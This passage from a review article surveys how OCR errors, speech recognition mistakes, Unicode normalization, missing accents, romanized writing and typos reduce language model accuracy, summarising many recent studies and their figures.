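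A competition in 2026 had better results. Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026) describe it in *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*. Four teams corrected newspapers and books in English, French and German without seeing the page images. The winning system, from the French national library and the company Mistral AI, reduced the character error rate from 2.26% to 0.50%. A British Library team using existing models without further training reached 1.06%. (The competition's rate differs slightly from CER and ignores capitals and punctuation.)

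The winners used a 24-billion-parameter model with extra training on the library's own pre-1900 documents, then on pairs of raw and corrected text. A separate step checked the model's corrections for invented, missing or needlessly changed text. It flagged 42% of them at first and 6% after repeated attempts.

The team also tested Qwen3-8B, with no extra training. The model reduced the English error rate from 2.15% to 1.76% but raised the French one from 1.76% to 1.85%. It improved far more French texts than it harmed, so a few large failures must have outweighed many small gains. The team discarded any output that was much shorter or longer than the original, which may explain why the model did less damage here than in the Visigothic study.

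Average error rates cannot show whether a particular correction is right. If OCR turns "Mr Hart" into "Mr Harl", a model may change it to "Mr Hall". This adds only one wrong letter, but it makes the error harder to notice because "Hall" is a plausible name. Piryani and colleagues' results hint at this problem. When Gemma 2 corrected the 83 hand-checked English passages before answering, the share of answers that matched the reference exactly rose from 9.4% to 12.3%, but the share that contained the reference fell from 46.2% to 43.1%. They report that both improved, which is inconsistent with these figures.

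### Reading the page image directly

Vision-language models take images as well as text, so they can transcribe a page or answer questions about it without a separate OCR program. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested such models on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's dictatorship, mostly typewritten and scanned from microfilm. On the median page, Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had a character error rate (CER) of 1.7%, against 5.7% for docTR, the best of the traditional programs. But Qwen's mean CER was 11.2%, slightly worse than docTR's 10.2%, because on some pages it skipped large parts of the text or repeated itself endlessly.

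The vision-language models also made errors that traditional OCR rarely makes. They added names to lists of people and replaced one person or country with another, often where the page was perfectly legible. Most filled unreadable patches with plausible words, despite instructions to mark them as illegible. Gardella and colleagues give examples rather than counts, so the frequency of these errors is unknown. But even one invented name is serious in an archive used to investigate human rights abuses.

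*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested how faithfully 15 systems copy printed pages containing deliberately misspelled words. Scrambled letters raised the English word error rate (WER) by up to 6.9 points for general vision-language models, but by less than 0.2 points for the two traditional programs. Some models silently restored the correct spelling. Such corrections made up 59% of the errors on scrambled words by olmOCR-2, a model built for transcription. olmOCR-2 miscopied only 4.8% of the scrambled words, so it corrected about 3% of them, though the paper describes figures like the 59% as shares of all scrambled words.

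Qwen3-VL-4B restored up to 10% of scrambled words of four to six letters, but none of eight or more. The misspellings also raised the model's error rate on the intact words around them from 0.4% to 2.9%. Gemini 3 Flash restored no scrambled words and was as faithful as traditional OCR, so vision-language models do not always rewrite what they transcribe. These were clean printed pages, though, and worn scans give a model more opportunity to guess.

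Less common scripts may be harder for models to read. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) altered characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic editions and found that all five vision-language models strayed further from the printed text than either traditional system. Training may help. In *Seeing is Believing?* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model rewarded for relying only on what was visible in damaged documents beat GPT-4o by about 28 points on a test of invented text.

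When layout matters, models can do better by answering from the image itself than from a transcription. *OCR-Reasoning Benchmark* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has 1,069 questions that require reasoning about images containing text. The best model given only the OCR text answered 33.3% correctly, while the best model given the image answered 46.8% correctly. These were different models, so the image may not account for the whole gap.

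OHRBench makes a closer comparison because the same model writes the answers each time. A system that searched and read page images scored 40.2, almost the same as one using Qwen2.5-VL's transcriptions (40.6) and well below one using hand-checked text (46.8). Images were better for charts and slightly better for tables, but worse for plain text, especially on dense newspaper pages.

Gardella and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of system because they may make errors in different places. An archive could run both and have a person check the original page wherever the outputs differ on a name, date or number.

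## Speech recognition errors and dictated prompts

Speech can reach a language model in two ways. In a cascade, an automatic speech recognition (ASR) system transcribes the recording, and a language model answers from the transcript alone. The language model can't check a doubtful word against the recording, so any transcription error becomes part of its input. A direct-audio model takes the recording directly as input.

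Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, give an example from a smart-home test with people talking in the background. Someone said "Heat down", the speech recognition system transcribed this as "Feet down", and the language model issued a command to deactivate an object called "feet".

### What word error rate measures

Word error rate (WER), defined earlier for scanned text, is also the standard measure of ASR accuracy. In the same test, "Is it going to rain on Monday" became "Is it going straight on Monday". Correcting this takes at least two edits, restoring "to" and changing "straight" to "rain". Two errors in the original seven words give a WER of 29%. WER can exceed 100% because inserted words also count as errors.

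WER gives every word the same weight. In "Please turn the heat down in the kitchen", dropping the "the" before "heat" and changing "heat" to "feet" both give a WER of 12.5%, but only the second error changes the command. A high WER can also be harmless. In *Lost in Transcription*, Havare, Mittal and colleagues (2026) report a question about programming in which ASR transcribed the function name "realloc()" as "real lock open close parentheses". Compared with the written question, the transcript has five errors in twelve words, a WER of 42%, yet a programmer could probably work out what the speaker meant.

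WER also doesn't show how errors are distributed. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a WER of 9% on eleven sentences could mean one wrong word in every eleven or one whole sentence missing from otherwise perfect text. The missing sentence would leave no visible gap in the transcript.

Speech recognition systems mostly output real words, so only the context can reveal an error, and a two-word command provides almost no context. Many wrong words are harmless, though. Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven current English dictation systems and found that between a third and a half of the wrong words were near-misses, such as "request" for "requests", or numbers written as words instead of digits or the reverse.

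*An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition(ASR) models* (Pulikodan et al., 2025) proposed counting how many of a language model's answers change because of transcription errors, instead of counting wrong words. One model wrote questions about a sentence, and another answered them twice, once from the correct text and once from the transcript. On one set of read sentences, the largest version of OpenAI's Whisper had a word error rate of 5.6%, but 14.8% of the answers changed in meaning.

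The method probably overstates how much transcription errors change the answers. On a second set of recordings, a system with a WER of 8.7% changed 30% of the answers, and one with a WER of 2.8% changed 26%. Many of those answers would presumably have differed even with a perfect transcript. The paper doesn't report a comparison of two sets of answers generated from the same correct text, which would show how many.

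### How transcription errors affect the answer

In *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) tested how much transcription noise models can tolerate. They converted transcripts of meetings, interviews and court cases into synthetic speech, added echo and increasing levels of office noise, and transcribed the audio with a small version of Whisper. The word error rate ranged from near zero to about 90%. They then had four models summarise meetings, answer questions and label the purpose of single utterances. The models were GPT-4o-mini and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

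Summaries got significantly worse only once the word error rate (WER) reached about 20%, though this threshold ranged from 7% to 30% across models. Smaller losses may start at lower error rates, since the thresholds mark where the drop became statistically detectable. The labelling scores changed little, mainly because the models did poorly on that task even with clean text.

Shapira and colleagues also tested correcting one type of word at a time. For summaries and questions, correcting names generally improved results most per word changed, while correcting only verbs or adverbs helped much less. In the worst transcripts, correcting all the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs lowered the WER from about 90% to 40%. GPT-4o-mini summarized these corrected transcripts much better than uncorrected transcripts with the same 40% WER. Verbs may matter more in spoken commands, where they often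 specify the action.

Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, asked whether a better language model can make up for a bad transcript. They turned 1,500 written Korean questions into synthetic speech, added noise and transcribed the result with Whisper. Four models then answered each transcribed question using a clean passage that contained the answer. The table shows how closely the models' answers matched the reference, on a scale of 0 to 100. Error rates are per character because word boundaries in Korean are often ambiguous.

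| Model | Correct question | 7% errors | 26% errors | 50% errors | Relative drop at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.9 | 79.5 | 66.6 | 51.8 | 37% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 66.3 | 63.6 | 55.6 | 46.9 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.9 | 82.4 | 71.0 | 58.0 | 32% |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 87.0 | 83.9 | 71.8 | 58.6 | 33% |

At a 7% error rate every model lost 3% to 4% of its score, and at 50% they all lost about a third. Jung and Choi conclude that the limit is the information lost in transcription rather than the language model's ability. That fits most of the table, although the larger Qwen model held up slightly better than the smaller one. A stronger model may help less here than with typos because transcription may replace a misheard word altogether, whereas a misspelled word still has most of its letters.

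A single wrong character can change the meaning of a question. In one Korean example, translated here, "the Qing dynasty" became "the first dynasty". Jung and Choi found 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged only 64.7 on them. They don't give its score on the correct versions of the same questions, so some of these questions may have been harder to begin with. Telling the models that the question came from speech recognition and might contain errors didn't help. The two larger models' scores hardly changed, and SOLAR's got worse.

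Technical terms are especially easy to mishear. In a study of dictated questions about code, Havare and colleagues list "ASCII" heard as "ask key" and "async" heard as "a sink". In English, a search system found the right code among its top five results for 92% of the original questions but 87% of the transcribed ones. When GPT-4o-mini repaired the transcripts first, the figure rose to 90%.

Errors were much more common in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil and Bengali questions containing English code terms, with word error rates (WERs) between about 35% and 73%. Some of these errors may be differences in script, since the recogniser wrote words like "Python" in Hindi letters. Repair lowered the WER in most cases but raised it in several Tamil cases, once from 50% to 68%.

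### Cascades compared with direct audio

A direct-audio model might avoid these losses because it doesn't have to produce a transcript first. Choi and colleagues compared the direct model Qwen2.5-Omni with a cascade of Whisper and a Qwen2.5 language model of the same size. They trained both on the same written commands and tested them on recorded speech with a babble of other voices added. The table gives the scores of the 7-billion-parameter versions. "Loud babble" means the background was as loud as the speaker.

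| What the system had to get right | Clean, direct | Clean, cascade | Loud babble, direct | Loud babble, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple smart-home command | 99.3 | 98.3 | 65.8 | 60.2 |
| Purpose of a home-assistant request | 86.0 | 82.0 | 33.3 | 26.1 |
| Details of a home-assistant request | 65.1 | 59.8 | 22.4 | 20.7 |
| Function call with its settings | 90.2 | 89.7 | 55.3 | 44.8 |

The direct model did better throughout, and its lead in getting whole commands right and in identifying their purpose grew with the noise. It interpreted "Heat down" correctly, but was less reliable on details such as names, dates and types of music. When someone asked for rap music, the cascade transcribed the request perfectly and chose rap, but the smaller direct model, with 3 billion parameters, chose rock. Among versions of this size, the direct model's lead on details disappeared once the babble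 became fairly loud.

Both designs are weak on details, however. Both 7-billion-parameter systems scored about 83 or 84 on details when given the correct text. Even with clean recordings, the direct model's score fell by 18 points and the cascade's by 24. The "rap" example therefore shows a kind of error that direct models can make, not that they generally handle details worse than cascades do.

Jung and Choi made a similar comparison in Korean. Qwen2.5-Omni beat the cascade by 3.7 points on clean speech and by 11.2 at the highest noise level. But Qwen2.5-Omni scored 85.0 on clean speech, while the cascade's language model scored 81.9 even when given the correct text. Part of Qwen2.5-Omni's lead must therefore come from answering the questions better, although it also lost a smaller share of its score to noise.

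*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) found that noise generally hurt models that process speech directly more than a cascade, which transcribes the speech first. The paper tested four direct models (Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and, for each of the first three, a cascade that combined Whisper with the same language model the direct model uses. With background babble as loud as the speaker, the reference cascade, which used Qwen2.5-7B, lost at most 4.2 points on any task, while the direct models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on judging sentiment and answering common-sense questions. Gemini was slightly better than this cascade at judging sentiment in clean speech but 5.6 points worse in noise.

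Ultravox behaved almost like a cascade. When Ultravox and its matching cascade both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. They also shared recognition errors. In a question about a subway, for example, both mistook "mountie" for "Amante", lost the clue that pointed to Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto.

The conflict probably reflects the particular models more than the two designs. Both studies that favour direct audio used Qwen2.5-Omni, which is newer than the Qwen2-Audio model that Billa tested, and all three used the same version of Whisper. The tasks also differed, and Choi and colleagues trained their models for the commands. Anyone choosing between a cascade and a direct model should test the candidates in the expected noise.

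### Spoken phrasing and automatic clean-up

Even a perfect transcript differs from a typed question, because people hesitate, repeat themselves and run sentences together when they speak. Some dictation tools use a language model to tidy the text before sending it. Hu and colleagues imitated both effects in HIVE, the set of input-altering programs described earlier. The table shows the relative change in accuracy across their six tasks.

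| Change to the written question | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Similar-sounding words swapped ("weak" for "week") | −0.4% |
| Numbers written as words | −2.0% |
| Capitals and punctuation removed | −2.7% |
| Rewritten as a prepared talk | −4.1% |
| Fillers such as "um" added | −4.4% |
| Rewritten as casual conversation | −7.4% |
| Conversational version, fillers removed | −7.6% |
| Conversational version, compressed | −24.1% |

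Adding fillers to a clean question reduces performance somewhat, but removing them from the conversational version did not improve performance. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining damage to run-on sentences, which make it unclear how the facts fit together. In one maths problem, each of two DVDs can be played 1,000 times, and they have already been played 356 and 135 times. Given the written version, Llama-3.1-8B correctly calculated that 1,509 plays remained. Given the conversational version, it applied the limit of 1,000 to both DVDs together and answered 509.

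Hu and colleagues examined 20 maths problems that Llama solved in written form but not in conversational form, and found no arithmetic mistakes. In eleven, the model misapplied or dropped a fact, and in five it lost track of the final question. In three more, the conversational rewrite had changed the problem's meaning. The model had trouble working out what to calculate, which may be why dictation did more harm than typing errors on maths and programming but not on multiple-choice questions, which list the possible answers.

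A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the conversational and compressed versions of the questions, and no one spoke them aloud, so they contain no mishearings and may not match how people talk. The compressed version is also closer to rewording than to noise. It cut questions from 41 words to 26 on average, and a second model judged that only 73% of them kept their original meaning. The loss on that 73% was 14.9%, compared with 24.1% for all compressed questions. A commercial tool with a stronger model might cause a smaller loss.

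Tests on real recordings suggest that lighter clean-up is safer. Mansoor and colleagues tried settings in Google's Gemini and ElevenLabs' dictation system that remove fillers, repeats and self-corrections. One speaker read prepared messages aloud in a quiet room. Clean-up lowered WER, measured against the written messages, from 6.9% to 3.9% for Gemini and from 12.8% to 5.1% for ElevenLabs. The study didn't give the transcripts to a language model, so it doesn't show whether the answers would improve. But Hu and colleagues' advice that dictation tools should leave the speaker's structure alone applies more clearly to heavy rewriting than to removing a repeated word.

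### Whose speech is transcribed worst

Average error rates also hide large differences between speakers. A 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, cited in *TRIDENT* (2025), found that five commercial ASR systems had an average WER of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) found a smaller gap in the Pacific Northwest of the United States. The four systems it tested averaged 15% for White speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for members of the Yakama Nation and 23% for Mexican Americans. Error rates differed even more between systems than between groups. Amazon's highest WER for any group (13%) was below Apple's lowest (14%).

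Newer systems haven't reliably closed the gap between accents. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent the systems transcribed worst. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 points of WER, and it shrank significantly over time in only two sets. Because the comparison uses the worst accent, it doesn't show the gap for a typical non-standard accent, and the averages include weak older systems. But in one set, even the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English had a WER 10 points higher for those speakers than for American speakers.

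Some recent models do better. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), two speech models transcribed six accents with word error rates between 5.8% and 9.1%, but the voices were synthetic and may have been easier to transcribe than real ones. Noisy recordings can also make a system look fairer than it is. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) found that relative differences between groups shrank in degraded audio because error rates rose for everyone.

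Transcripts of some dialects are close to useless. The eleven systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested on Emirati Arabic had word error rates (WERs) of 49% to 62%. Some of the errors may be acceptable variants, because the dialect has no standard spelling. *TRIDENT* cites a WER of 89% for Whisper on Jamaican Patois, and 30% for a smaller version of Whisper trained on recordings of Patois. Much of the problem is therefore a lack of suitable training data.

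Speech recognition systems can drop whole sentences when people mix languages. When Mansoor and colleagues selected only English in the settings, Gemini, Deepgram and their own installation of Whisper left out the other language in 86% to 99% of two-language recordings. Selecting both languages reduced this to between 33% and 46%.

Systems also differ in how well they transcribe whispering, which people may do to avoid being overheard. On recordings of 107 people reading the same passage, Zoom's WER rose from 0.9% in normal speech to 25.0% in whispers, mostly because it left words out. The WER of OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe rose only from 1.3% to 2.1%.

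The largest gaps in accuracy affect people with speech impairments. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tested eight commercial systems on speech from people with dysarthria, a weakness or poor control of the speech muscles. The leading systems had a word error rate of 1% to 2% in mild cases, but every system exceeded 51% in severe ones. The four systems built on multimodal language models did no better than the others in severe cases, so knowledge of language didn't make up for the unclear sound.

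Typing is not always a good alternative for people whose speech is poorly recognized. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites earlier research that found ASR also works less well for people with Parkinson's disease. In the small touchscreen experiment described earlier, people with Parkinson's made far more typing errors than young adults.

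## Missing accents, Unicode variants and romanized writing

Text that looks normal on a screen can still reach a language model as an unusual string of characters. Unicode, the standard behind almost all digital text, gives each character a number called a code point. It can represent the "é" in "café" either as a single code point or as a plain "e" followed by a code point that adds an accent to it. In UTF-8 the first form takes two bytes and the second takes three, so a tokenizer may split the two versions of "café" differently. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer's vocabulary may even contain two separate tokens for "é".

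Software usually makes this choice without the writer's knowledge. According to the Unicode Consortium's guide *Normalization*, much of the web uses the single code point, but the macOS Finder still splits accented letters in file names. Someone who pastes a file name from a Mac into a prompt may therefore send the rarer form.

### Look-alikes, invisible characters and styled letters

TokSuite, the set of 14 small models that differ only in their tokenizers, includes several tests of this kind. The table shows relative drops in accuracy, averaged over the 14 models. A negative figure means accuracy rose.

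| Change to the text | Language | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters, such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a" | English | 0.11 |
| Invisible characters inserted | Chinese | −0.01 |
| Invisible characters inserted | Farsi | 0.24 |
| Typing on an Arabic keyboard | Farsi | 0.43 |
| Styled letters, such as ⓟⓐⓡⓘⓢ | English | 0.53 |

Invisible characters often get into text by accident. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes the cleaning of a large collection of scanned books, reports that OCR programs sometimes output zero-width spaces. Farsi, however, needs a similar character, the zero-width non-joiner, to keep certain letters within a word from connecting. Deleting every invisible character would therefore damage Farsi text, but a misplaced one can also disrupt the spacing and joining of letters.

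The Arabic keyboard is a more ordinary source of look-alikes than Cyrillic. Its "k" and "y" look the same as the Farsi letters in many positions but have different code points, and it lacks four other Farsi letters. The models lost about four times as much accuracy on Farsi typed with this keyboard as they did on the English look-alikes.

### What NFC and NFKC do

Unicode normalization converts such variants into one standard encoding. The two forms that matter most here are NFC, where C stands for composition, and NFKC, where K stands for compatibility. They rest on two kinds of equivalence, which *Stringalign* (2026) explains. Canonically equivalent characters, like the two versions of "é", should always look the same. Compatibility equivalents, like "²" and "2", may differ in both look and meaning. NFC merges only the first kind, and NFKC merges both. Each works in three steps:

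1. It decomposes characters. NFC splits accented letters into letter and accent. NFKC does this too, and also replaces styled letters and other special forms with plain ones.
2. It puts the marks on each letter in a fixed order.
3. It composes letters and marks into single characters again where it can.

Take the string "ⓒafé 10²", with a circled "c", an "é" stored in two parts and a raised 2.

| Stage | NFC | NFKC |
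|---|---|---|
| Stored text | ⓒ, a, f, e, accent, space, 1, 0, ² | ⓒ, a, f, e, accent, space, 1, 0, ² |
| After decomposition | ⓒ, a, f, e, accent, space, 1, 0, ² | c, a, f, e, accent, space, 1, 0, 2 |
| After composition | ⓒ, a, f, é, space, 1, 0, ² | c, a, f, é, space, 1, 0, 2 |

NFC fixes the "é" and changes nothing else. NFKC also converts the circled letter to a plain one, but it turns 10² (100) into 102.

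Normalization also puts the marks on a letter in a fixed order. This matters in Arabic and Hebrew, where one letter can carry several marks, and two people may type them in different orders but get the same word on screen. NFC usually combines a letter and its marks into one character, but there are exceptions. *Delta Tokenizer* (2026) describes a letter of Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, that NFC splits into a base letter and a dot.

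Because NFKC loses information, the Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers, such as user names. *Institutional Books* similarly stores text in NFC and uses NFKC only to detect duplicate passages. *Data interference* (2025), a study of text collections, notes that others call NFKC "destructive" but adopts it because it makes equivalent strings easier to find and the original characters can be kept in separate metadata.

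Ten of TokSuite's 14 tokenizers apply no normalization, and only XGLM's applies NFKC. With styled letters, the XGLM model's relative drop was 0.11, while the other models' drops ranged from 0.51 to 0.61. This is one of the clearest tokenizer effects in the study. However, Altıntaş and colleagues say that NFKC also prevents the model from representing or writing styled characters faithfully.

NFKC also leaves styles unchanged if Unicode doesn't link them to plain letters. On upside-down text, the XGLM model lost 0.87, compared with an average of 0.60. NFKC doesn't turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one either, because Unicode treats them as different letters. The XGLM model lost only 0.03 on English look-alikes, but so did the Phi-3 model, whose tokenizer applies no normalization.

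### Accents that people leave out

No form of normalization can restore an accent that nobody typed. *A Survey on Vietnamese Document Analysis and Recognition* (2025) notes that in Vietnamese, "ma" means "ghost", "má" means "mother" and "mà" means "but". *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) lists five Yoruba words that all become "ede" without their marks: the words for language, crayfish, trap and balcony, and the name of a town. News sites, including the BBC's, often leave these marks out.

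Many Yoruba words are ambiguous without their marks. *Yo-ByT5* (2026) cites a count over about a million words, in which 85% of the words carried marks and 32% of the distinct unmarked forms had two or more valid readings. Much of the meaning can be recovered from context, since a sentence about cooking will usually rule out "language" and "balcony", but a short search query may not provide enough.

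In *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?*, Ha, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested four classifiers, which choose from a list of labels and write no text. Removing all accents lowered their average scores by 9.5 to 15.5 points. The next table gives results for JEV, the strongest of the four, which scored 69.4 on clean text. The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weighs every category equally.

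| Change | Characters altered | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Accents removed | 18.3% | 9.5 |
| Simulated typos | 4.9% | 3.1 |
| Texting style ("ko" for "không", not) | 2.1% | 1.1 |

Missing accents do by far the most damage per message, as Ha and colleagues conclude, but missing accents also altered nearly four times as many characters as the typos did. For each 1% of characters altered, JEV lost about 0.5 points to missing accents, 0.6 to typos and 0.5 to texting style. Vietnamese without accents is therefore hard mainly because so many of its letters normally have accents. Three of the four classifiers have only about 300 million parameters, and a large chat model may recover much more from context.

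Turkish typed on an English keyboard loses marks in the same way, so "açı" (angle) and "acı" (pain) both become "aci". The average drop in TokSuite was 0.16 for Turkish and 0.18 for the Italian equivalent. TokenMonster's tokenizer uses NFD, which stores every accent separately, so a missing mark should leave the rest of the word unchanged. Its model showed no drop on Turkish but a drop of 0.21 on Italian, so the advantage isn't reliable.

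### Correct marks that models seldom see

Arabic, Hebrew and Farsi usually leave short vowels unwritten. Readers infer them from context, and writers add marks only where they want to be precise. These marks can resolve ambiguity. *DeformAr* (2025) gives the example of an Arabic word that means "Spanish" with a certain mark and either "Spain" or "Spanish" without it. A model that labelled names tended to treat such ambiguous words as ordinary words rather than names.

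In TokSuite, models did much worse on text with accents and vowel marks, even though the extra information might be expected to help. The average relative drop was 0.44 across two tests, Farsi with its optional vowel marks added (0.41) and Chinese written in Pinyin, the standard Latin spelling of Mandarin, with tone marks (0.49). This average therefore doesn't measure the effect of missing accents.

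The Farsi marks are correct, but they change the string. Marking the first vowel of "کتاب" (ketab, book) inserts a character between its first two letters, so a tokenizer that has a single token for the plain word can't use it. But ByT5, which reads bytes instead of subword tokens, still lost 0.42, slightly more than average, so fragmentation isn't the whole explanation. The more basic problem seems to be that Farsi training text rarely contains the marks, so the model has had little chance to learn that the marked and unmarked forms are the same word.

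Incorrect accents in Italian, such as "é" for "è", caused a drop of only 0.10. Performance apparently depends on how familiar the resulting text is, and correctness matters only because correct text is more common. Among released models, which were trained on far more text, the average drop on accents and vowel marks was 0.31, and the largest was 0.49.

The Chinese result was the opposite. Pinyin without tone marks caused a loss of 0.60, and adding the correct marks reduced the loss to 0.49. Most of that remaining loss must come from replacing Chinese characters with Latin letters.

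### Why romanized spelling varies

Romanized writing uses Latin letters for a language normally written in another script. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) gives the example of the Hindi "aap kaise hain" (how are you?), written "आप कैसे हैं" in Devanagari. The practice is very common. In a sample of health messages sent on WhatsApp in India, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (*Script Gap*, 2025) found that 702 of 860 Hindi messages and 383 of 523 Telugu messages were romanized. Yet several standard multilingual tests, including XQuAD and MLQA, contain no romanized text.

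Most people never learn a standard way to spell Hindi in Latin letters, so they spell by sound and often leave out letters. One message reads "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", which asks what one should and shouldn't do in the eighth month. The writer spells "what" first as "kya" and then as "ky". Others would write "karna" for "krna" and "chahiye" for "chaiye". *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) argues that models have little to learn from because there is no large, well-organised collection of text with these variations.

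Arabic speakers often use digits for sounds that Latin letters lack, as in "mar7aba" (hello). Altıntaş and colleagues tested digit spellings in Farsi, but the results varied too much between tokenizers, from a gain of 0.23 to a loss of 0.42, to support much of a conclusion about Arabic. Pinyin has a standard spelling, but people usually omit its tone marks, so "mai" can mean either "buy" or "sell".

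### Fewer tokens, lower scores

Latin letters take up less space than Devanagari (14 bytes instead of 29 for the Hindi greeting above). *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) describes an earlier system, RomanSetu, that romanized Indian languages for models trained mainly on English. RomanSetu cut the number of tokens by a factor of two to four and matched native-script performance on a range of tasks, so Latin script is not an obstacle in itself.

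Even when romanized text takes fewer tokens, they may not be the right ones. For example, a tokenizer will usually give the romanized Hindi words "main" (I) and "to" (then) the same tokens as the English words with those spellings. The model has to infer the language from the neighbouring words, which may also have unusual spellings.

In TokSuite, the accuracy drop was 0.55 for romanized Farsi and 0.60 for Pinyin without tones. Given the clean scores, this leaves accuracy of roughly 35% and 37% on four-option questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The models are small and were trained on very little romanized text, so these figures show a worst case.

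Larger models also lose accuracy on romanized text. Khullar and colleagues asked eight models to sort the health messages by urgency. The five strongest, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 1 to 8 points lower on romanized messages than on native-script ones. Sarvam-M, a model specialised for Indian languages, scored nearly 7 points lower. Nepali had the largest gaps, up to 24 points.

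Different people wrote the messages in the two scripts, so the messages may differ in other ways. As a control, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 453 English health prompts into both scripts in six languages. The five models tested still scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanized versions. This is good evidence that the script itself matters. GPT-4o's spelling was probably tidier than real users', so the true drop may be larger.

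Converting the real messages before classifying them removed most of the gap. GPT-4o converted the messages for both models in this table. The scores are F1, weighted by category size.

| Input | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Native-script messages | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Romanized messages | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanized, converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| Romanized, translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |

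GPT-4o gained 4 points from its own conversions of the romanized text. It could evidently read that text well enough to rewrite it, but used this ability less when classifying the messages directly. Part of the gain may come from tidier spelling rather than the change of script.

Khullar and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 judge whether Qwen3-32B had understood each prompt, based on its written reasoning. On the prompts judged to be understood in both scripts, Qwen3-32B still scored lower in romanized form (70.9) than in native script (74.8). Most errors on romanized Telugu and Kannada came with a failure to understand the text. Most errors on romanized Hindi did not, partly because some of them would have occurred in any script.

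The gap may come partly from how models store languages. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that models process native and romanized text with largely separate sets of internal units. The paper treats the models' translations of romanized text as proof that they still understand it, but this proof is weak for Hindi. In four comparisons, scores for translation into English fell from 0.58–0.76 in native script to 0.14–0.53 in Latin letters.

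### Typos in different languages

Typos can also reduce performance more in some languages than in others when the text is in its usual script. Zhao and colleagues reported results by language for MulTypo, the keyboard-based typo generator. The table shows the relative drops in performance when 10% of words contain typos.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
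| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |

Averaged over the three families, Arabic, Hindi and Bengali lost 7% to 11%, compared with 2% to 4% for English, French, German and Greek. The pattern is most consistent in Hindi. OLMo's small loss in Bengali means little, because its clean score was only 20.3. The Arabic figures also need some caution, because raters didn't find MulTypo's Arabic typos more natural than random ones.

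Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope best with languages that have plenty of training text and use the Latin script. They describe English as consistently the most robust, but Qwen lost more in English than in French, German, Russian or Arabic. Russian has abundant training text, yet Gemma and OLMo lost more in Russian than in any other language, while Qwen lost less than 5%. Losses were small in Greek, even though it doesn't use the Latin script. Some of these differences may come from the tests, because a language needed only three of the datasets to appear in the table, so the averages can cover different tasks.

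The same problem affects their finding that Gemma translates more robustly from English than into it. They put typos only in the source text, so the model read misspelled English in one direction and misspelled Hindi, Russian or another language in the other. Gemma also handled English typos well on the other tasks, so the result may show only that Gemma is robust to typos in English.

One could test whether direction matters by changing only the target language, for example by having a model translate the same misspelled German sentences into English and into French. If the losses were similar, the target language would matter little, and the difference that Zhao and colleagues found would come from the language of the typos.

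## Informal spelling, slang and learner English

Many unusual spellings are deliberate. People lengthen a word for emphasis ("soooo"), shorten it to save time ("tmrw"), spell it by sound ("shud") or write it the way their region pronounces it. They also use slang, where the spelling may be standard but the meaning is new or local. People writing in a second language depart from standard English unintentionally, often in grammar and word choice as well as spelling.

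### Why some forms are easy and others hard

A model best handles forms that were common in its training text. "Tmrw" and "u" appear so often online that it can learn them like ordinary words. Lengthened words are less predictable, because writers can add any number of extra letters to "so". A spelling that reflects a local pronunciation may be common in one city's chats and nearly absent elsewhere. Terms that came into use after the developers collected the training data can't appear in that data.

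Slang differs from misspelling because the letters and tokens are often familiar, but the model has to recognise that the word doesn't have its usual meaning. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) tested how well models could define queer slang from online posts. The definitions were worst when the models saw only the term, and improved when the prompt mentioned slang or included an example sentence. All the models had similar scores, below the human level.

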